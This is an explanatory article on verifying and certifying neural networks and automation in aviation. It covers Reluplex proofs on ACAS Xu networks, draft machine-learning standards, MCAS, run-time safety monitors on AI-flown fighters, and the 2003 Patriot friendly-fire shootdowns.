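They checked, among other properties, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. They defined this situation as an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet a second. Reluplex then searches for a counterexample, which is a set of inputs within those ranges for which the network advises "clear of conflict". If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

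The difficulty comes from the network's nodes. Each one adds up its inputs and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the solver already had a list of which nodes were positive, it could treat the whole network as linear equations and use the simplex method, a standard technique from the 1940s. But 300 nodes with two states each allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

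Reluplex avoids trying them all by breaking the ReLU rule for a while. A toy network with one input *x* shows how. It has two internal nodes and one output:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a - b$$

The property is that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. The solver searches for a counterexample, with *x* in that range and *y* at 1.5 or more. It first treats *a* and *b* as free numbers that cannot be negative, so it can set *x* = 0, *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0. These values satisfy the equation for *y*, but *a* should be 0. Raising *x* to 1.5 would repair *a* but take *x* out of its range. The solver then uses the limits on *x*. Since *x* is never negative, *b* must be 0 and *a* must equal *x*, so *y* equals *x* and cannot exceed 1. This rules out a counterexample without checking the two states of each node separately.

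In a real network, Reluplex repeats such repairs many times. After repairing the same node five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the node positive and one with it at zero. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the nodes, the limits often determined which case applied to each of the others. Reluplex can still take impractically long in the worst case, because the general problem is NP-complete and no known method solves every instance quickly.

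The team compared Reluplex with five established solvers on eight easy questions about two of the networks. The best of the five answered three within four hours, while Reluplex answered all eight, none in more than 93 seconds. It then tried ten more realistic properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
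| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder dead ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder dead ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
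| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": switch to "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| Far-away intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

Reluplex refuted the property about "weak left" by finding a situation in which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to copy. Simulations had already shown signs of the same error, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would fix it.

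The 35 refutations in the second row arose instead because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A network that has just ordered a turn may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. The team decided this behaviour was acceptable, which meant they had written down a property the system didn't need. They discovered this only because the solver refuted the property.

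### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the ranges and networks that someone chose to check. Six of the ten properties each involved only one of the 45 networks. The ranges can also make a property less useful than its plain-language description suggests. In the head-on property, the two aircraft are no more than 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet a second, so they will meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. The proof rules out an absurd answer at the last moment, but it isn't evidence that the network would have ordered a turn early enough to help.

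Each property also covers only one piece of advice, but an encounter involves a long series of them, with both aircraft moving in between. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still alternate between advising left and right turns until the aircraft collided. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining their method with an analysis of whether following the advice keeps aircraft apart.

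The solver's proofs also assume that the inputs are accurate. If a sensor reports that an intruder 1,600 feet ahead is 10 miles away, the network may correctly advise "clear of conflict" for the inputs it received. The team did check whether small input errors could change the advice. At one of five test points, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the inputs would alter it, but found a change of 0.05 or less that did. Proving that small changes would not alter the advice for all points at once was feasible only for small networks.

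The proofs themselves could also be wrong, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error as it runs and rebuilds its equations if the error grows too large. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. An authority that wanted to rely on such a proof at level A would probably insist on a second program to check it.

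### The standard kept the tables

The networks remained an experiment. RTCA (2020), the American body that publishes DO-178C, issued the ACAS Xu standard as DO-386 in December 2020, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, published the algorithms in *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020). GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, reproduces text from the standard that refers to optimised lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) also describes the certified tables as the exact logic used in operation.

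Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with those tables. The networks' advice matched the table's in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it was to turn. An overall average would have hidden the low agreement on turns, because most of the table covers situations without a conflict.

These figures are far below the 90 to 94 per cent that Julian and colleagues reported, but the two teams tested different things. Julian's table had 120 million situations, while each of the five tables in the newer study has nearly 90 million. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from changes to the table after the networks were trained. Whatever the cause, those networks could not serve today as a faithful copy of the certified logic.

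Other engineers have proposed keeping parts of the table as a backup where a network is unreliable, but that raises the storage for each table from about 0.5 megabytes to at least 65. Boniol and colleagues instead compress the table using a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that checks one yes-or-no condition about the inputs at a time and merges branches that end in the same answers. This works well for ACAS Xu because large neighbouring regions of the table contain the same advice. Each table shrinks from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, and the advice stays identical for every entry. On a small embedded computer, a lookup took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for the network.

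Checking a property also becomes simpler. The engineers build one diagram for the situations the property covers and another for the advice that would violate it, then combine them with the diagram of the table. If the result is empty, the property holds for the entire table, with no rounding error. The method can also handle relations between inputs, such as "the intruder is slower than we are". The team proved that an intruder approaching slowly from behind gets "clear of conflict" in all five tables.

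Boniol and colleagues also report that several properties Reluplex had verified on networks are false for the tables, but the two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. Reluplex proved the "strong right" property only for a case where the previous advice was "clear of conflict", and the corresponding table also satisfies it. The property fails in two other tables, but Reluplex never checked it on the corresponding networks. Another property, about strong turns at large vertical separation, fails on some tables, but Reluplex ran out of time when checking it. The clearest conflict concerns the limit on the score for "clear of conflict". However, the diagrams do not store scores, so Boniol and colleagues almost certainly did not test exactly the same statement.

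When a certified table violates a sensible-sounding property, either the table or the property is wrong. No solver can determine which, so a pilot or an engineer has to look at the counterexample.

Leaving out the costs is also the main limitation of the diagrams. ACAS Xu needs the costs when it faces several intruders at once, because it combines those for each intruder before choosing a manoeuvre. Julian and colleagues also describe averaging the costs over several possible positions when the sensors are uncertain. The networks produce costs, so they could be used for both. Other researchers have extended Reluplex to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). Properties are harder to state for images because nobody has an equation for every picture that contains an aircraft, whereas "an intruder within 1,800 feet" is a range of numbers.

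### Why a trained network breaks traceability

In ordinary software, the requirement about intruders more than ten miles away becomes a line of code that compares a distance with a limit. An inspector can read the line, and a test can cover both outcomes. In an ACAS Xu network, all 13,000 or so numbers may contribute to the answer, and none corresponds to the ten-mile limit. Training produced the numbers from examples, so an inspector can trace them to the data but not to a requirement.

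Testing also loses one of its main safeguards when the software is a neural network. DO-178C requires developers to measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised, because an untested part may contain an undetected mistake. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that an inspector can learn almost nothing about a neural network from this measure. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

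The ACAS Xu networks always give the same advice for the same inputs, unlike many language models. Zietsman attributes the trouble largely to AI being non-deterministic, which does not describe these networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues more accurately describe the outputs of trained models as neither random nor unpredictable, and attribute the problem to logic that comes from correlations in data instead of from requirements that people wrote.

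A computer generated the lookup table's numbers too, and no engineer could justify each one. But the table has a finite number of entries, so engineers can check every one against the behavior they expect. A network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so engineers need a solver or a statistical argument to draw any conclusions about inputs they did not test.

### ED-324 and EASA's proposals

Industry and regulators have been working on a replacement for the missing trace since 2019, in a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE. The committee's draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, keeps DO-178C for the ordinary software around a trained model and adds a separate development process for the model. Together, the two processes are meant to provide *learning assurance*, confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the data and the training.

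The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same concept. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act. The ACAS Xu networks help illustrate four of the main requirements in EASA's guidance and the draft standard.

Developers must show that their data are complete, accurate and representative. This is unusually easy for a network that copies a table, because the table contains the correct answer for every entry. Developers of a camera system that detects other aircraft have no such table, and must argue that they have collected enough pictures of small aircraft against bright cloud.

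They must also define the operational design domain and check that the data cover it. The Stanford team's ranges for speed and distance are a simple example of such a domain. If a new drone can fly faster than any aircraft in the table, its operator cannot rely on the old evidence.

The third demand is evidence that the model generalises, meaning that it works on cases it never saw in training. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants this evidence to be quantitative and to come from test data that the developers kept separate. Under the formula used for flight hours, correct advice in all of 30,000 independent test encounters supports an error rate below about 1 in 10,000, provided that the encounters resemble real ones. A test set is therefore no better than test flying for demonstrating an error rate of one in a billion.

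Finally, EASA expects operators to monitor the system in service for declining performance and for changes in the data it receives. For ACAS Xu, this might mean logging encounters and looking for types of aircraft that were rare when the engineers built the model.

None of this replaces traceability for the most dangerous functions. SAE International and EUROCAE said in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the first issue of the draft standard would go no higher than level C. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis produces level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also will not at first accept machine learning in components at those two levels.

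The first issue also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. The ACAS Xu networks meet both conditions. The first issue excludes reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning. NPA 2025-07 is somewhat broader because it includes unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not systems that run with little or no human involvement.

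Both texts are still proposals. The committee's first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's own page, now gives a publication target of 31 December 2026 and lists ED-324 as a draft. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

EASA opened NPA 2025-07 for three months of comments. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and write the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 lists its recent work on AI but does not mention a second proposal, so that proposal had probably not appeared by then. The paper does list a new draft of EASA's technical guidance from 3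 June 2026. EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. The draft is for comment and is not binding.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual products before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for starting with functions whose failure would do little harm and using existing certification methods wherever they still work. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and limits the first approvals to learned AI. Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence that product needs in a document called an issue paper.

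Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) describe one case that went through this process. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, had built a small neural network that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules. One of the three authors, Cofer, works for Collins, so the paper's favourable tone is unsurprising. The function is also level D, and a pilot who gets bad advice from it wastes some fuel. The case shows that the paperwork is possible, but we can learn little from it about a network that steers an aircraft away from a collision.

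The FAA has also expressed doubts about ED-324, because the draft focuses more on how developers build a model than on how the finished model behaves. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the installed system meets them. The ACAS Xu networks support this position. Their developers trained them carefully on a complete set of data, but it still took a direct check of the finished networks to find the "weak left" error, and a comparison with the current tables to find how often the turning advice differed.

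Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that manufacturers will have to certify the same product twice if the two authorities do not converge. When they wrote, the FAA had a roadmap and individual agreements but no general standard for machine learning in aircraft.

### MCAS and the wrong hazard rating

A learned function is hard to trace, but a system with no learned parts can satisfy the traditional process and still be deadly. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. It repeatedly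 pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had made a mistake in the hazard analysis by rating an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. If Boeing had rated the hazard "catastrophic", the rule against single faults would have forbidden the company to rely on one sensor.

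More verification of the code would not have helped. A solver like Reluplex could have proved, correctly, that MCAS lowers the nose for every sensor reading above the limit. The crews needed somebody to ask whether the reading was true and what the crews would do if it wasn't.

The draft ED-324 depends on the same kind of judgement. A rating of major leads to level C, the highest level the draft covers. If a manufacturer underrated the danger of a learned function failing, as Boeing did with MCAS, the function would fall within the standard, and its developers could meet every objective for data and training without reconsidering what the pilots would do. In its paper for the September conference, EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A convincing answer would have to include trials in which crews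 face the failure unexpectedly and with all its alarms.

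## An AI-flown fighter and the monitor that can overrule it

The draft civil standard for machine learning in aircraft covers nothing above level C and excludes reinforcement learning, so it offers no way to approve a trained network that steers an aircraft out of danger. The US Air Force nevertheless began letting learned software fly a fighter in December 2022. It had no proof that the software was safe, so it relied on pilots in the cockpit who could switch it off. Engineers have since flown the same aircraft with a program that could do part of those pilots' job.

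### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. It chose the dogfight, close combat between aircraft that can see each other, because human pilots must master it before taking on more complicated missions. In August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other in a contest.

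*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how one team trained its entry. The agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulated fights, progressing from easy tasks to harder ones. In its hierarchical design, one trained policy chose which of several specialised policies should fly.

The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, where an aircraft that flies straight at its opponent risks only points. But The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

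The first real aircraft the AI agents flew was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights with AI agents, which it shared with DARPA, between 1 and 16 December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four developers flew their agents against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. DARPA saved a year or more by skipping a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft. The agents performed somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, though DARPA reported no major problems.

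By September 2023, after 21 test flights in DARPA's programme, the X-62A was ready to fly against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

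### What the flights measured

Defense One (2024) reported that officials refused to say how often the AI won, citing national security. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, as saying in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's tests. He added that this was true of the test as DARPA had structured it, and he did not say whether he meant simulated or real fights.

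The safety record is encouraging but short. Even if the pilots had never needed to intervene in the 21 flights, that would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that they would need to intervene on fewer than about one flight in seven. The team also kept changing the software, altering more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, or nearly 5,000 per flight, so no single version built up much of a record.

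The tests also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on training such agents, notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors integrated and faced no uncooperative adversaries or contested environments. Its AI presumably never had to find an enemy on a noisy radar or decide whether a contact was hostile.

DARPA measured how much test pilots trusted the software by recording their physical responses with cockpit sensors in jet trainers. The software handled the dogfight while the pilots managed the wider battle. These recordings can show whether a pilot relaxes when the software is flying, but not whether the pilot is right to relax.

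The Defense Department said the team had trained and tested the agents to follow safety rules "in advance of formal verification methods". In other words, the agents had learned to avoid the ground and other aircraft, but nobody had proved that they always would. The safety pilot was the final protection, and still is on the standard F-16s that the Air Force has since converted for AI tests, where the pilot can take back control by flipping a switch, according to DARPA (2026).

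A human pilot has little time to prevent a collision at these speeds, and an uncrewed fighter has no pilot on board. If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were at most 1.1 seconds from a collision when 2,000 feet apart. Kendall put the best pilot's reaction time at a few tenths of a second, which leaves less than a second to recognise the danger and get out of the way.

### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

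Run-time assurance gives the safety pilot's job to a program. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on dangerous machines and for updating control software while a machine is running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has four parts:

- an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, such as a neural network
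- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified
- a monitor that watches the state of the aircraft
- a switch that hands control to the backup when the monitor calls for it

Deciding when the monitor should switch to the backup is the hard part. An aircraft in a steep dive 50 metres above the ground hasn't hit anything yet, but no manoeuvre can save it, so the monitor must switch before the aircraft gets into such a state. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the aircraft safe. The monitor switches at the boundary of this region.

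The attraction is that engineers can concentrate their effort on the backup, monitor and switch, which are small enough to trace and test in the traditional way. Suppose a neural network would fly into the ground once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent it one time in a million. The combined rate is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9} \text{ crashes per hour}$$

This is the civil limit for catastrophic failures, and a fairly mediocre network is enough to meet it. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one faulty altitude reading both causes the network to make an error and prevents the monitor from intervening, the true rate could be far higher.

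ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice, sets out methods of this kind for bounding the behaviour of aircraft with functions too complex to verify directly. Engineers disagree about how much of the protective layer they need to verify beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts designs that require extensive verification of the backup with designs that assume nothing about it and check its plans in flight.

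Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their monitor accepts a new command only if it can verify a safe plan for what follows. If the check fails, the aircraft carries out the last plan that passed. The neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision. The safety guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft will move.

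### When to pull up

Automatic ground-collision avoidance applies the same idea with a human pilot as the unverified controller. Pilots can lose consciousness or their sense of direction in hard turns, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, the backup takes over, rolling the wings level and pulling the nose up.

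How high must the aircraft be when the system acts? Suppose it is diving at speed *v* and angle *γ*, the system takes *t* seconds to respond, and the pull-up then bends the path upwards with acceleration *a*. The height lost is

$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{a}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses 125 metres of height during a one-second delay. If it then pulls up with a net turning acceleration of 4 g, it follows a circular path with a radius of about 1,594 metres and loses another 214 metres before it is level. The monitor must therefore act at least 340 metres above the ground. Because gravity works against the turn, the wings have to produce nearly 5 g to achieve a net 4 g.

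| Dive angle | Height lost in a one-second delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Minimum height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 65 m | 54 m | 119 m |
| 30° | 125 m | 214 m | 339 m |
| 45° | 177 m | 467 m | 644 m |
| 60° | 217 m | 797 m | 1,014 m |

A real system needs an extra margin. If the aircraft is banked and takes another second to roll level, the 30-degree dive requires 125 metres more. If the altitude reading could be 30 metres too high and the terrain map 20 metres too low, the system needs another 50 metres. But with a generous margin, a fighter that flies low to hide from radar will keep triggering the system, and pilots who find this a nuisance may want to switch the system off.

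Aircraft saved are also harder to count than aircraft lost, because each time the system pulls up, someone has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered without it.

### A monitor on the X-62A

A sudden switch to the backup takes all control away from the pilot or the AI. Singletary and colleagues built a gentler monitor, called Guardrails, which mixes the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h)}$$

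Here *h* is the safety margin and *β* sets how early the monitor starts intervening. The computer finds *h* by repeatedly simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and taking the smallest margin along the way. *λ* is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and is 1 at the edge of the recovery region, where the backup has full control.

Suppose the pilot would roll towards forbidden airspace at 40 degrees a second, and the backup would roll away from it at 20. When *λ* is 0.5, the aircraft rolls towards the airspace at 10 degrees a second, and when *λ* reaches 0.9, it rolls away at 14.

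The team flew Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The altitude floor was at 18,700 feet, so a failure would have broken a rule without damaging the aircraft. Guardrails kept the aircraft above the floor, below a ceiling at 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace every time. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the team modeled.

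These are good results, but Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, and the aircraft was flown by a human rather than an AI. A human is a sensible choice for a first test because a pilot can be told to try to exceed the limits. But a neural network might send rapid or strange commands that no pilot would think of.

### Where a monitor falls short

In both 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system acting on data from one faulty sensor overrode the pilots. A ground-collision monitor given a false altitude could likewise pull the aircraft up needlessly or fail to pull it up. To avoid common-cause failures in learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

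Guardrails also needs every limit expressed as a number it can compute, such as height above a floor. Some rules of combat fit this form. "Keep the line of fire clear" could mean that no friendly aircraft may be within 10 degrees of the missile's path. The monitor can check the angle easily, but it needs data on which aircraft are friendly. There is no comparable measure of how close the AI is to mistaking an airliner for a bomber. A bad tactic is just as hard to catch, because an AI that chases a decoy away from the aircraft it should be protecting may never break a safety limit.

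Frequent intervention can be dangerous because switching quickly between two controllers can make an aircraft unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. In the altitude tests, the X-62A bobbed up and down near the floor as the pilot and Guardrails worked against each other. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control. Another remedy is for the monitor to take over at, for example, 340 metres and hand back control only above 600. In a dogfight, though, an opponent who knew these thresholds could dive to force the AI's aircraft to break off.

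Sometimes there is no safe backup. An aircraft just after take-off has almost no height to lose, and one with a failed engine can't hold a level turn. In a tight formation, a pull-up that avoids the ground could hit the aircraft above. A monitor can do little in these situations unless it acts early enough to keep the aircraft out of them.

### Fighters without a cockpit

The Air Force is moving from the X-62A to collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. It plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, and both companies won production contracts in June 2026.

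Other companies supply the software that plans and carries out the mission, and this software passes commands to the aircraft's own flight controls. Shield AI's Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). Collins Aerospace's software on the YFQ-42A took mission-level commands from a person on the ground during a flight of more than four hours (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*).

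On 6 April 2026, General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that the company traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flights after safety reviews and software changes. The company's president told Aviation Week in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the autopilot was a new high-performance design.

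On that account, the fault was in the flight controls, not in the software that makes tactical decisions. This matters for run-time assurance because a monitor usually sends its recovery commands through the same flight controls, as Guardrails did on the X-62A. If those controls use the wrong centre of gravity, the aircraft may not pull up correctly even when the monitor is right to order it. The accident also happened close to the ground, where any backup would have had very little room to act.

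The tests became more ambitious in the autumn. In October, an F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to a YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. According to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation on 26 October and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, but Shield AI did not say how many aircraft or which models took part. A YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The target was digital, so the firing probably tested the missile's release more than the choice of a real target.

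The companies do much of the early testing themselves, but the Air Force's test squadrons also took part in the F-22 flight. A separate Experimental Operations Unit practises using the aircraft as a combat unit would. In July it refuelled, loaded and relaunched YFQ-44As at a base in Nevada while the Air Force's operational test centre collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The Air Force and the companies have mostly announced firsts, which show that something can work once but not how often it fails.

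Shield AI also hopes that the Air Force will be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update, even though the company had released it gradually over weeks. A Simplex monitor would make overnight updates less risky, because engineers could leave the monitor and backup unchanged while they replaced the software above them. The monitor and backup would still keep the aircraft from flying into the ground, but they would not protect against an update that made the software worse at identifying targets.

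The F-22 test suggests that the pilot will choose the task and the aircraft will work out how to do it. For a different programme that uses Hivemind in attack drones, Shield AI (2026) promises that humans will "remain in control of strike decisions". Kendall has argued that a person who tries to intervene in an AI's dogfight will lose, because people are too slow. That objection is weaker at long range. Two aircraft 50 kilometres apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour need about 93 seconds to meet, which gives a pilot time to approve or refuse a shot. But she may have several uncrewed aircraft to direct, and she will often have to decide based on what their sensors and software report about a target she can't see.

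## Mistaken engagements: Patriot missiles in 2003 and drones in Ukraine

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries, which are ground-based and fire missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The operators saw their targets only as symbols on a screen, but they could have stopped both engagements. In Ukraine, a drone may have lost contact with its pilot by the time it reaches its target, and then nobody can call it off.

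### How a Patriot engagement works

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies it by flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

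Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot and similar systems. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly that high, but the Patriot works in lower airspace that may be full of them. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast for a person to control each step of the engagement. The Army gained confidence in automatic mode and relied on it from then on.

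### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado and killed both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's screen had shown an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the crew. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

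The Tornado should still have identified itself as friendly. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal from the ground. The battery could send an encrypted query, called Mode 4, but the Tornado did not answer. Its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from answering in Mode 1 as well.

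The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, and had taught them little about spotting false alarms.

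### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people time to check the target again.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, returning to an aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and seconds later another battery did too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes a US Central Command summary saying that the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

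The batteries had reported a missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". The batteries' agreement was very weak evidence of a real missile, because the same interference could have produced both reports.

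At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare to fire. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. A missile launched, and its seeker detected White's jet instead of a ballistic missile. White died in the crash.

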